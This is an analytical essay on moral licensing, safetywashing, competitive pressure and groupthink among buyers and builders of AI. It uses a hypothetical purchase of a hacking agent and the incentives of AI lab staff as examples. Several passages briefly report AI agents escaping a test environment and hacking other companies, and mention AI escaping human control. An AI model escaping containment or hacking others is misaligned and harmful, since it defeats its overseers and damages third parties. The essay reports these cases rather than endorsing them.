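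Individual experiments also disagree about whether an audience matters. In Monin and Miller's third experiment, some students made the second hiring choice for a new experimenter, who would not see their first choice. They favoured a White officer almost as much (4.8) as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), while students without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves, but the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups. Ferguson and colleagues describe one study that found licensing only when both acts were public and another that found it only when the bad act was private.

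#### Why an audience might help

If observers are lenient towards people with a good record, people have a reason to make their good deeds known. Ran and colleagues tested for this leniency by asking students at Peking University to judge Li, a character who hacks into other players' online gaming accounts and gives some of them to friends. In one study, half of the 355 students first read that Li had helped raise nearly 800,000 yuan online for earthquake victims. They condemned Li less than the other students did, at 4.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.85. Both groups still thought the hacking was wrong, which fits the credits explanation better than the credentials one.

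The difference is large, but the students were judging a fictional character who had not harmed them. In another of the studies, students who identified with the victim condemned the character more and forgave less than those who identified with the perpetrator or a bystander. A board that hears about the hospital training may therefore judge the purchase less harshly than a customer whose savings the agent could help someone steal.

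People may also seek moral credentials in advance. In three studies reported in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who expected to do something that could look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to show that they were not racist. Some similar experiments from the same period later failed to replicate, so this finding needs the same caution.

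None of these experiments involved a decision about AI. Still, they suggest a simple way to run the check:

1. List the good deeds that appear in the lead's memo to the board.
2. For each one, ask which figure it changes: the saving, the expected loss per person or the replacement rate.
3. Delete any that change none of them, and see whether the memo still makes a case.
4. Compare the dates of those deeds with the date of the first meeting with the vendor.

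Suppose the memo mentions the isolated machine the firm will run the agent on, the hospital training, and the lead's new place on an industry committee for responsible AI. Only the isolated machine stays in the memo, because it lowers the chance of theft and the other two don't change any figure. If the lead joined the committee a week after meeting the vendor, that is a reason to look more closely at the memo, but it proves little, because someone who has just learned what hacking agents can do might join out of worry.

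### Companies that do good

In a field experiment, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving (*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, 2021). The number of workers who shirked their main duties was 24% higher among those who heard about it. List and Momeni attribute this to licensing, meaning that working for a generous employer felt like a good deed, and the workers then allowed themselves to cheat that employer.

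Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. They hired online workers to make market research calls to phone numbers they secretly owned, so they could compare reported calls with actual calls. Workers who learned that the employer was socially responsible falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honour code had a similar effect (0.54 fewer). Neither measure stopped workers from claiming bonuses they had not earned.

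Burbano and Chiles also criticise the wording in a 2017 version of List and Momeni's paper, where the effect was statistically significant only when the employer said that it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". So the workers may have needed to feel that the good deed was partly their own. In Burbano and Chiles's experiment, workers who said they volunteered for charities misreported more, which would fit the idea that people's own good deeds license them to misbehave. But the volunteering was self-reported, and volunteers may differ from other people in many ways.

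This could matter at an AI company that tells its engineers the company's safety research belongs to all of them. An engineer who had no part in that research might feel they had contributed and examine the product they are building less carefully. No study discussed here has tested this, and in both experiments the workers cheated their employer rather than the public. A company could easily test the wording of such messages.

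#### Safetywashing

Critics of AI companies use the word "safetywashing" for safety work that makes a company look more careful than it is. The post *Safetywashing*, on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea from greenwashing, in which companies mislead people about how environmentally friendly they are. Its example is the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve it owns in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post adds that greenwashing often does some good. The preserve gives butterflies somewhere to live, but it does nothing about the harm from oil.

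The same can be true of safety work at AI companies. A vendor of hacking agents might fund AI safety research and still sell to buyers it has not checked. The research could be excellent without making the vendor's agent any harder to steal. *Beware safety-washing*, a similar post, advises people to criticise organisations for what is bad in itself, and to explain why the safety work they showcase does not address the harm. For the security lead, this means asking how the vendor verifies its customers rather than how many safety papers it has published. A rule for buyers that rewarded visible safety work regardless of what the work prevents would make the same mistake as counting papers.

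Some evidence suggests that public commitments weaken under pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The report found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful. The highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how a watchdog tracks changes to company policies, and concludes that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

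These reports do not show licensing, which would require evidence that a company took more risk because of its earlier safety work. The same pattern would appear if a company made sincere promises and then faced stronger competition, or if it never meant to keep its promises. A company that knowingly uses safety work as publicity is deceiving others, and the remedy is for outsiders to check what it has done.

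Researchers have also studied how talking about safety affects a company's standing. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyses public safety documents from leading generative AI companies to see how the wording establishes authority, responsibility and legitimacy. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953. Those executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies, in Kayser-Bril's account, talk about many possible future risks.

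The risks may be real even if such talk helps the companies, and some of the people who warn about them gain nothing by it. Kayser-Bril's argument is best used on particular claims. For example, if a vendor answers a question about stolen copies by describing its concern about superintelligence, the lead still needs an answer to the question.

People who refuse AI can also treat refusal as a good deed. A scientist who has publicly given up chatbots for environmental reasons might feel less troubled about flying to a conference. The evidence that people do this is no better than the evidence about adopters. By Kumar and colleagues' estimate, a person would have to avoid heavy chatbot use for about 16 years to make up for the flight from Munich to Paris in Danzer and Holzmann's experiment.

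## Telling self-deception from competitive pressure

The main alternative explanation to motivated reasoning is competitive pressure. A security lead whose judgement passes all the earlier checks may still buy the hacking agent, because refusing alone would be a large disadvantage and change little. The lead is then in a competitive trap, where each person gains by adopting but most would prefer that nobody did.

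### Two rival firms

Suppose two rival firms are each deciding whether to buy the agent, which saves its owner 200,000 euros a year. If only one firm buys, it can charge less and take contracts from the other worth 150,000 euros in profit. So far the harm has fallen on strangers, but suppose each purchase also helps attackers enough to cost each firm 150,000 euros a year, whichever firm bought. The table shows what the lead's firm gains or loses in a year, in euros, compared with neither firm buying.

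| | Rival declines | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead declines** | 0 | −300,000 |
| **Lead buys** | 200,000 | −100,000 |

If the rival declines, the lead's firm gains 200,000 euros by buying and nothing by declining. If the rival buys, buying reduces the firm's loss from 300,000 euros to 100,000. Buying therefore leaves the firm 200,000 euros better off in either case, and the same is true for the rival. Both buy and each loses 100,000 euros, although neither would have lost anything if both had declined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when both leads know every number in the table.

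The strangers still lose 500,000 euros for each purchase. A lead who counted the strangers' losses in full would refuse, since the firm gains only 200,000 by buying. But a lead who values a stranger's euro at less than 40% of the firm's would buy, and if half the harm would happen anyway, that threshold rises to 80%. Such a lead may see the harm clearly and care about it, but not enough to give up the firm's gain by refusing alone, so competitive pressure can explain the purchase even though it doesn't justify it.

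### Models that need no denial

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar trap among firms that replace workers with AI. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but shares the resulting loss of demand with its competitors. Suppose each automated task saves its firm 1 euro and costs ten firms 3 euros of revenue between them, or 0.30 euros each. A firm that automates alone gains 0.70 euros, but if all ten automate, each saves 1 euro and loses 3. In this model, discussion alone doesn't help, because each firm still does best by automating even if they all acknowledge that restraint would raise profits.

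In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026), the trap comes from the AI itself getting worse. In their model, people work in pairs and share the result, and each person can do the work, leave it to generative AI or do nothing. Baumann and colleagues assume that AI deteriorates when developers train it on earlier AI output (model collapse), so each user slightly lowers its quality for everyone.

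With one set of values from the paper, two people who both do their own work each get a benefit of 4.5 and spend 2 on effort, which leaves 2.5. AI takes only 1.5 of effort. It matches human work when almost nobody uses it, but its benefit falls by 2 if everybody does. The formulas then give these payoffs:

| Share of people using AI | Payoff for someone who does the work | Payoff for someone who uses AI |
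|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 2.44 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.94 | 1.69 |

The earliest users gain, others copy them, and use spreads until half the population relies on AI. Nobody can then do better by switching, and everyone gets 2.25, down from 2.5. The people in this model have no beliefs about harm and just imitate whoever is doing better, so a bad collective result doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

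The result depends on the type of work. Baumann and colleagues prove the loss for work that people would do without AI and that some still do by hand after AI arrives. The proof does not depend on the exact rate at which quality falls. In their model, AI makes people better off when it does chores that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing meetings. But people who get used to AI for chores may go on to use it where it does damage. The loss remains a possible harm, because AI models have so far improved while their use has spread. Developers could reduce this harm by tracking which training data came from AI.

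### Parents who believed the warning and still paid

One way to detect a real trap is to ask people who use a product whether they would prefer that it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram. The platforms benefited students by the usual measure, but left them worse off once the researchers counted how a popular platform hurts people who stay off it.

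Some of the same economists then studied AI in experiments with parents of teenagers, reported in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. They gave a separate amount for each case in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents could win either the subscription or a random sum of money, depending on their stated amount, and the rules made an honest answer their best choice.

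All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. About half also read that high-school students who had access to a chatbot for a semester later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. This warning lowered parents' estimates of how AI affects students' skills by about 0.43 standard deviations, and on average they went from expecting a benefit to expecting harm.

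The warning didn't reduce what parents would pay. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025, working paper) reports a difference of 36 cents on an average of about $23 (p = 0.747, so a gap at least this large would appear about three times in four even if the warning had no effect). Parents would pay $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI, and their offers were over 60% higher when 80% of teenagers used it than when 20% did. The share of parents who would prefer that no student could use AI rose from 44% to 57% with the warning.

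This is evidence against denial in that setting. Parents protecting their wish to buy would have had reason to doubt the warning and little reason to want a ban. These parents accepted unwelcome evidence, wanted a rule against the product, and were still willing to pay for it. A later experiment with 674 parents also counts against the possibility that they took other people's use as a sign that AI was good. Parents who learned that 80% of teenagers in their state used AI did not rate the product significantly higher than parents who learned that 40% did, and were about as likely to support a ban.

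#### The parents' own reasons

The researchers also asked 458 parents why they supported a ban but let their own teenager use AI. A research assistant sorted the answers into categories. The largest, at 20.1%, was social pressure, with replies such as "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers." Another 12.9% said they limited or supervised their teenager's use, and the same share said their teenager used AI only outside schoolwork. About 11% said they had no control over their teenager's use.

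Bursztyn and colleagues regard 20% as a lower bound because written answers are imprecise. Even so, most parents didn't mention falling behind. Parents who limited the use may have been right that this was safer, or may have chosen a comfortable reason, and we can't tell which from their answers. The question also pointed out that their behaviour contradicted their opinion, which invites people to defend themselves.

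Information can have a stronger effect than it did in the main experiment. In a second experiment, with 999 parents who did not read about the benefits, the same warning reduced offers by $4.22, about 19%, and made parents roughly a third less responsive to other teenagers' use. In another version, stronger evidence of harm also lowered demand. In both, parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI.

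Parents differ from practitioners in the sense used here because the harm in this experiment falls on their own children, which gives them good reason to take a warning seriously. The security lead, whose purchase harms strangers, has less reason to. The researchers also measured beliefs about students in general. A parent can believe that AI weakens most students while assuming that their own child will be fine, so the researchers may have missed some wishful thinking. Parents also gave up nothing by supporting a ban in a survey. The experiment shows that people can adopt a technology under pressure without denying its harm, but it doesn't show how often professionals do so.

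### Employees who ask for a brake

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories, who have a direct stake, describe each company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies.

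The trap account predicts that people will accept that there is a danger, ask for something that would bind everyone, and keep building in the meantime. In *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures and comments posted on GitHub, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that their company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down.

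The statement can't show how the employees who didn't sign see the risk. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 4% of staff signed on the first day: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Many employees may not have seen the statement. Others may think the risk is small or prefer not to think about it.

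Signing also committed people to very little. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz admires the letter partly because its wording lets people with very different views of the danger sign it. That is useful for a coalition, but it makes a signature weak evidence of how much harm a person expects or what they would give up to prevent it.

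The statement describes competitive pressure on companies and countries, which does not by itself explain why each signatory stays. An engineer who resigns may give up a large salary, shares and interesting work, but does not personally lose a race to China. They may reasonably believe that a replacement would be less careful, but that claim needs the same test as any other replacement argument.

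The companies may also have more room to act alone than the statement suggests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the hacking incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Mowshowitz argues that more spending on safety would be in each lab's interest, and that all of them spend far too little. If that is right, competitive pressure can't explain the shortfall, but misjudgement or a preference for more exciting work could.

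The labs could also act without waiting for the federal government. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted them to start designing mechanisms voluntarily. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the labs to work together. Competition law is an obstacle to such agreements, as Stephanie Chan of Google pointed out in her comment on the statement.

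*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. This fits the idea that each was waiting for the others, but a lab gives up less by endorsing a slower pace than by delaying a model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that proposes legislation and covers voluntary action by Anthropic. Acting before a law requires it is better evidence of a company's sincerity than supporting the law.

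### How pressure and self-deception feed each other

Pressure gives people a reason to want the harm to be small. Suppose both leads in the earlier table come to believe that each purchase costs each firm 75,000 euros, half the true figure. They would have bought anyway, so the mistake doesn't change their decisions. But they now expect each firm to gain 200,000 − 2 × 75,000 = 50,000 euros when both buy, when in fact each loses 100,000. They no longer see that both firms would be better off if neither bought, so they see no reason to support a rule against buying. Any estimate below 100,000 euros would have the same effect.

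Self-deception also adds to competitive pressure. Leads who deceive themselves about the harm buy early, and each purchase makes it harder for leads who still see the harm to refuse. Colleagues inside a company can also pick up one another's denial. People may exaggerate the pressure too. In Danzer and Holzmann's flight experiment, participants who read an excuse came to think that more people chose the flight. A lead who wants the agent may similarly overestimate how many rivals have one and feel forced to keep up. To check, the lead can count the rivals known to own an agent and find out which contracts the firm has lost to them.

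### Three questions

The lead, or somebody assessing the lead's decision, can ask:

1. Does the lead accept the harm, as a figure or a range that a critic would recognise?
2. Would the lead support a binding rule that also covered their own firm?
3. Would the lead stop if the others stopped?

| Accepts the harm | Supports the rule | Would stop | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Competitive pressure |
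| Yes | Yes | No | Wants the gain, and was using pressure as an excuse |
| Yes | No | No | Prefers the gain, or thinks the rule would do more damage |
| No | No | No | Honest disagreement or self-deception |
| No | Yes | Either | The rule may serve some other interest |

The answers are only clues. Someone who denies the harm may be right, and the way to find out is to apply the earlier checks on evidence and standards of proof. A lead may oppose a rule for good reasons, for example because criminals would ignore it.

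Supporting a rule can also be self-interested, since a rule that is easy for a large firm to follow may keep smaller rivals out. Critics raise this objection, known as regulatory capture, against AI companies that ask for regulation. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's reply that it depends on the content of the regulation, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies down. The content is the right thing to check, because a lead's support for a rule is more convincing if the rule would burden their own firm at least as much as its rivals.

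The question about stopping separates fear of losing from the wish to gain. In the payoff table, a rival's purchase threatens the lead's firm with a loss of 300,000 euros. If the rival doesn't buy, that threat disappears, but the lead could still make 200,000 euros by buying. A lead who was buying only to keep up would then stop, while one who cared only about the firm's profit would still buy. In one of the experiments with parents, a majority of them said they would not let their child use AI if classmates did not, though they never had to act on that answer.

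Since rivals rarely stop at a convenient moment, the lead can write the condition down in advance, such as "We will not renew if our two main competitors don't." The condition has to be one that could be met. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had. That may be what a full stop requires, but anyone could set such a demanding condition without expecting it to be met. It therefore helps to ask what smaller step they would take if only one or two rivals joined.

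Cheap precautions provide a test that doesn't depend on rivals. A lead who believes the harm is real but feels forced to buy should still keep the agent on an isolated machine and choose a vendor that checks its customers, as long as these steps cost little. A lead who skips them can't blame competition, and has probably either stopped believing in the harm or never cared much about it.

If the lead is only under competitive pressure, more warnings may change little, as happened with the parents. If the lead has also underestimated the harm, someone with no stake in the decision should redo the estimate first, because a lead who doesn't see the harm is unlikely to support a rule that binds the rivals too.

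People who refuse AI can be under pressure too. A penetration tester may avoid AI agents because colleagues would think less of anyone who used one. The tester can ask themselves whether they accept that an agent would find some holes faster, whether they would support a professional rule allowing supervised use, and whether they would use one if their colleagues did. If all three answers are yes, the tester's refusal is weak evidence that the agent is dangerous.

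## Judging a decision made by an organisation

A security lead rarely decides alone to buy a hacking agent. The lead drafts the case, the finance director checks the savings, the chief executive shortens the memo and the board votes. Suppose the agent would save 200,000 euros a year and an honest estimate of its harm would be 500,000 euros a year. The lead, the finance director and the chief executive all want the purchase, and each, without lying, takes 30% off the harm figure they receive by giving the agent the benefit of some doubt. The board then sees a harm of 171,500 euros, which is less than the savings.

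Extra reviewers help when their errors are independent, because some guess too high and others too low, but they help much less when they all gain from the same answer. Someone judging the firm's decision should therefore find out who first put a number on the harm, who changed it later, and what each of them stood to gain. Colleagues can also make one another more or less willing to look at bad news.

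### Why denial can spread through a group

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou asks when a group of reasonable people will all ignore a warning they have all seen. Bénabou took the title from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used the word in 1972 for a cluster of symptoms in disastrous policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. In Bénabou's model nobody has private information, so people can't be following others who seem to know more.

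The model works like this:

1. The members of a group share a project. Each chooses whether to press on or stop, and pressing on takes effort.
2. Everyone sees the same news about the project. It is good with probability q. If it is good, each member gains θH when everybody presses on. If it is bad, the figure is θL, which may be a loss.
3. A member's result depends on their own choice with weight α and on the average choice of the others with weight 1 − α. A low α means that members share a common fate.
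4. A member who sees bad news can accept it and stop, or put it out of mind and press on.
5. Until the outcome arrives, members feel hope or dread about it. The number s measures how much that feeling matters to them compared with the outcome itself.

In an example company, q is 0.8, θH is 10 points, θL is −10, α is 0.2, s is 0.25 and pressing on takes 1 point of effort. The table shows one employee's payoff, including hope and dread, after bad news arrives.

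| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee accepts it** | 0 | −10 |
| **Employee denies it** | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If the colleagues accept the news, they stop, and an employee who also stops gets 0. An employee who denies it gains 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from hope, but loses 1 to effort and 0.2 × 10 = 2 when the outcome arrives, for a total of −0.5. The employee therefore does better by accepting the news.

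If the colleagues deny the news, they continue with the project and the employee loses 8 points whatever the employee does. Someone who accepts the news also dreads that loss, which takes away another 0.25 × 8 = 2 points. Someone who denies it loses the full 10 and spends 1 on effort, but feels hope worth 1.5. The hope is weaker than before because people who know that they tend to forget bad news can't trust their own optimism much. They rely instead on the 80% chance that the news was good, which gives an expected value of 6, and a quarter of that is 1.5.

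An employee in denial loses 3 points in both columns, 1 in effort and 2 in damage. Denial brings 2.5 points of comfort when colleagues are honest and 3.5 when they are in denial, so each employee does better by doing what the others do. Either culture can therefore sustain itself, although everybody is 9.5 points worse off in the culture of denial. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

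The formal condition for both cultures to be possible is:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the loss that other people's denial inflicts on each member, here 0.8 × 10 = 8. The left-hand side is the hope that members lose because they can't fully trust their own optimism, here 0.2 × 20 = 4. So when the condition holds, other people's denial increases the dread a member wants to escape by more than it reduces their hope. The outcome also depends on s, which measures how strongly people feel hope and dread. With these numbers, everyone faces bad news when s is below about 0.21, and everyone denies it when s is above about 0.30. Between those values, either culture is stable.

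The effect is weaker when employees can leave. If 70% of each employee's result depended on their own choice, the right-hand side would fall to 3 and the condition would no longer hold. An employee in denial would also lose 8 points and gain at most 2.5 in comfort, so nobody would choose denial. Bénabou therefore expects groupthink in close-knit groups whose members cannot easily leave, for example because their savings, skills or reputations are tied to the firm. In a hierarchy, managers affect their staff more than staff affect managers, so staff tend to adopt their managers' realism or denial.

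Optimism can also be good for a group. If carrying on after bad news still benefits the others, as when bank staff keep issuing safe mortgages in a mild recession, each person's optimism makes the news less bad for everyone else. The others then have less reason to deny the news, which limits how far denial spreads.

The projects that Bénabou considers most at risk involve new and complex technology that usually pays off but occasionally leads to disaster. AI companies fit that description. The hacking agent fits his model less well, because the model applies only when the disaster hurts the organisation's own members. When the harm falls on strangers, a colleague's denial doesn't make the truth more painful for the lead, unless the lead cares a good deal about those strangers or the firm would have to pay for the damage. Harm spread over many people is easier to ignore in the first place,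 but this mechanism does less to spread the ignorance among colleagues.

### Professionals who believed their own side

When the article appeared, nobody had formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole firm or market. The best evidence Bénabou could cite came from the 2008 financial crisis. Cheng and colleagues compared mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities with property lawyers and with analysts who covered other industries. When house prices peaked, the mortgage managers bought homes more often than the other two groups, and took longer to sell once prices fell. Foote and colleagues found that banks kept many of their own mortgage securities and took huge losses. The banks' analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do, but thought one very unlikely.

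People who were merely deceiving their customers would have kept their own money out of housing. But the mortgage managers may have chosen that career because they already believed housing was a good investment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their wishes from that of their prior beliefs.

Experiments on conflicts of interest can show how an interest affects judgement, because the experimenters choose who has which interest. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave participants the same information about a company and asked them to value it while acting for its buyer or its seller, or as an auditor working for one of them. Participants on the seller's side gave higher values. The gap remained when they gave private estimates and had a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed the figures they had reported.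 In 2002, some of the same researchers described a study of 139 professional auditors in the *Harvard Business Review*. Auditors who imagined that a company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than auditors who imagined working for an outside party.

Those auditors only imagined their clients. Real auditors risk a lawsuit, but they also have a fee to lose and often a relationship with the client that has lasted years. If auditors sincerely believe their own figures, punishing them for lying will do little. Changing who chooses and pays them would help more.

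Employees who judge whether their company's AI model is safe are in a similar position, and many of them also own part of the company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. A hypothetical employee who owns 0.001% of a $2 trillion company has shares worth $20 million. If delaying a release cut the company's value by 5%, that employee would lose $1 million, which is a lot to give up over a doubtful test result.

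### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who trained AI models at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

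The news reports differ on some details. Nolan dates the announcement to Monday, but the Associated Press and CNN give Tuesday. The headline in Fortune refers to three years at "the lab", although Coxon had spent three years at the two companies combined. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon, that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

Anthropic's employees receive shares as part of their pay, but they have to stay for six months before any of the shares are theirs to keep. Coxon left two months too early and got none. Mills doesn't say how much they would have been worth. Coxon still holds OpenAI shares, so he would probably lose money if the whole industry slowed down, as he hopes it will.

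Giving up the shares makes it more believable that Coxon is sincere, since he could have waited two months and then posted the same warning. It is weaker evidence that he is right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help people justify pushing ahead.

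Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), gives his estimate of the chance as under 10% over the next decade. Nolan quotes Hubinger's post as saying "greater than 10 percent", which is more likely to be right because it is a direct quotation. Hubinger later added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power.

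Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people tend to be more concerned about the technology. He wrote that the companies continue developing it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These statements are hard to explain as simple denial. In Bénabou's model, people in denial put bad news out of mind, but here senior staff are repeating it to millions of strangers. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well and were "locked in a race to get there first".

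#### Where a stake could still affect the judgement

An employee can accept that AI might kill everyone and still be biased about whether their own company makes this more or less likely. Suppose they put the risk at 10% with their company developing AI. The company prevents an expected 80 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive today if the risk would be 11% without it, and causes as many if the risk would be 9%. No experiment can distinguish a 9% risk of extinction from an 11% one, so the employee can find a persuasive case for either.

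Kunda's account predicts that people are freest to believe what they like on questions of this kind. An employee can be completely honest about the size of the danger, which is well known and accepted by colleagues, and still let their personal stake decide the harder question of how the company itself affects that danger. A check on a company should therefore ask how its staff reached their view of the company's own effect, because their view of the overall danger is weak evidence of how they did so.

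### The case for staying

There are good arguments for working at such a company, and they don't require anyone to play down the risk.

Some safety research requires more access to the most powerful models than outsiders usually have. A company at the frontier can also develop a cheap safeguard, show its rivals that customers don't mind it, and give regulators a working example to require of everyone. When it publishes evidence that its own product is dangerous, people have more reason to listen because doing so could cost it sales.

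If the most careful company dropped out, its customers would buy from the others and some of its staff would join them. Rivals who don't believe in the risks would be pleased. This is the replacement argument again, and judging it requires an estimate of how much of the company's contribution to the race others would replace. If the company keeps setting the pace, they may replace much less than all of it.

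Many employees also sincerely believe in the benefits, and if they are right, delay would do harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Whether someone should support the delay therefore depends on whether they think a year of safety research would lower the risk that much. However, one company stopping alone would delay the technology by much less than a year.

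A person may also think that their company does harm overall but that their own job there does good. A safety researcher whose post would otherwise stay empty could reasonably take this view, but it's harder to justify for someone who makes the models more capable.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI companies' warnings about extinction are sincere, because their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and independent experts share them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Cynics have suggested that companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from present harms, or to persuade governments to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander's points are good evidence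 against the idea that the companies invented the danger, but they don't bear on whether building the technology is the right response to it.

### What the critics say

In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) compares what AI leaders say with what they do. He points out that many people who signed the July letter on pacing AI development then went back to building more powerful models. Nolan gives the example of OpenAI, which took steps to pause training after its models hacked another company, but on 28 August began to train a new model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

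The critics disagree about the motive. Nick Couldry blames capitalism. Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) describes the companies as a "predatory computational power driven solely by profit-seeking". David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave Canada's parliament several motives, including the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway, the "desire to make tons of money", and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity (openparliament.ca). He thought their main mistake was believing that governments can't stop the race, since governments could restrict the chips it depends on.

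Dan Hendrycks, who also works on AI safety, puts more blame on moral theory than on money. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all beings that can feel. The theory gives no special weight to humans. If AI systems could feel, and could turn electricity into more happiness than people can, the theory would favour giving them most of the world's resources. Few of these people would endorse human extinction, Hendrycks says, but some might accept a risk of it to keep such a future possible. For instance, they might resist a democratic vote to keep humans in control of AI.

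The evidence that these beliefs are common is weak. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. He also cites the ties between company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but staff can have those ties without accepting the strangest conclusions people draw from the movement's ideas.

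Utilitarianism also supports caution at least as well as it supports racing. An AI that escapes human control might not be happy or care whether anyone else is. If the future could contain an enormous amount of wellbeing, losing it would be far worse than reaching it ten years late. A utilitarian who uses the theory to justify racing must therefore also believe that their own company makes the future safer. A large shareholding makes that belief attractive, so utilitarianism and financial interest can both lead the same person to support racing.

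Hendrycks's essay doesn't consider money as a motive, while Couldry's subtitle treats it as the only one. The fact that staff stay supports neither view, because greed, utilitarianism and an honest wish to reduce the risk would all give them a reason to stay.

### Telling principle from interest

Principle and interest predict different behaviour only when they conflict, or when one of them changes and the other doesn't. These are the places to look:

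| Evidence | What would suggest principle | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the person has accepted | Giving up shares, promotion or an interesting project because of a safety concern | A public resignation can also bring attention and influence |
| Conditions for leaving | The person wrote them down early, and they could really occur | People may reinterpret the conditions when the time comes |
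| Views before and after the stake changes | Estimates of the danger stay the same after shares vest | Someone may keep to an old view out of pride |
| The same argument from a rival | The person accepts "we are safer than the others" from other companies that believe it too | The person's company may really be safer |

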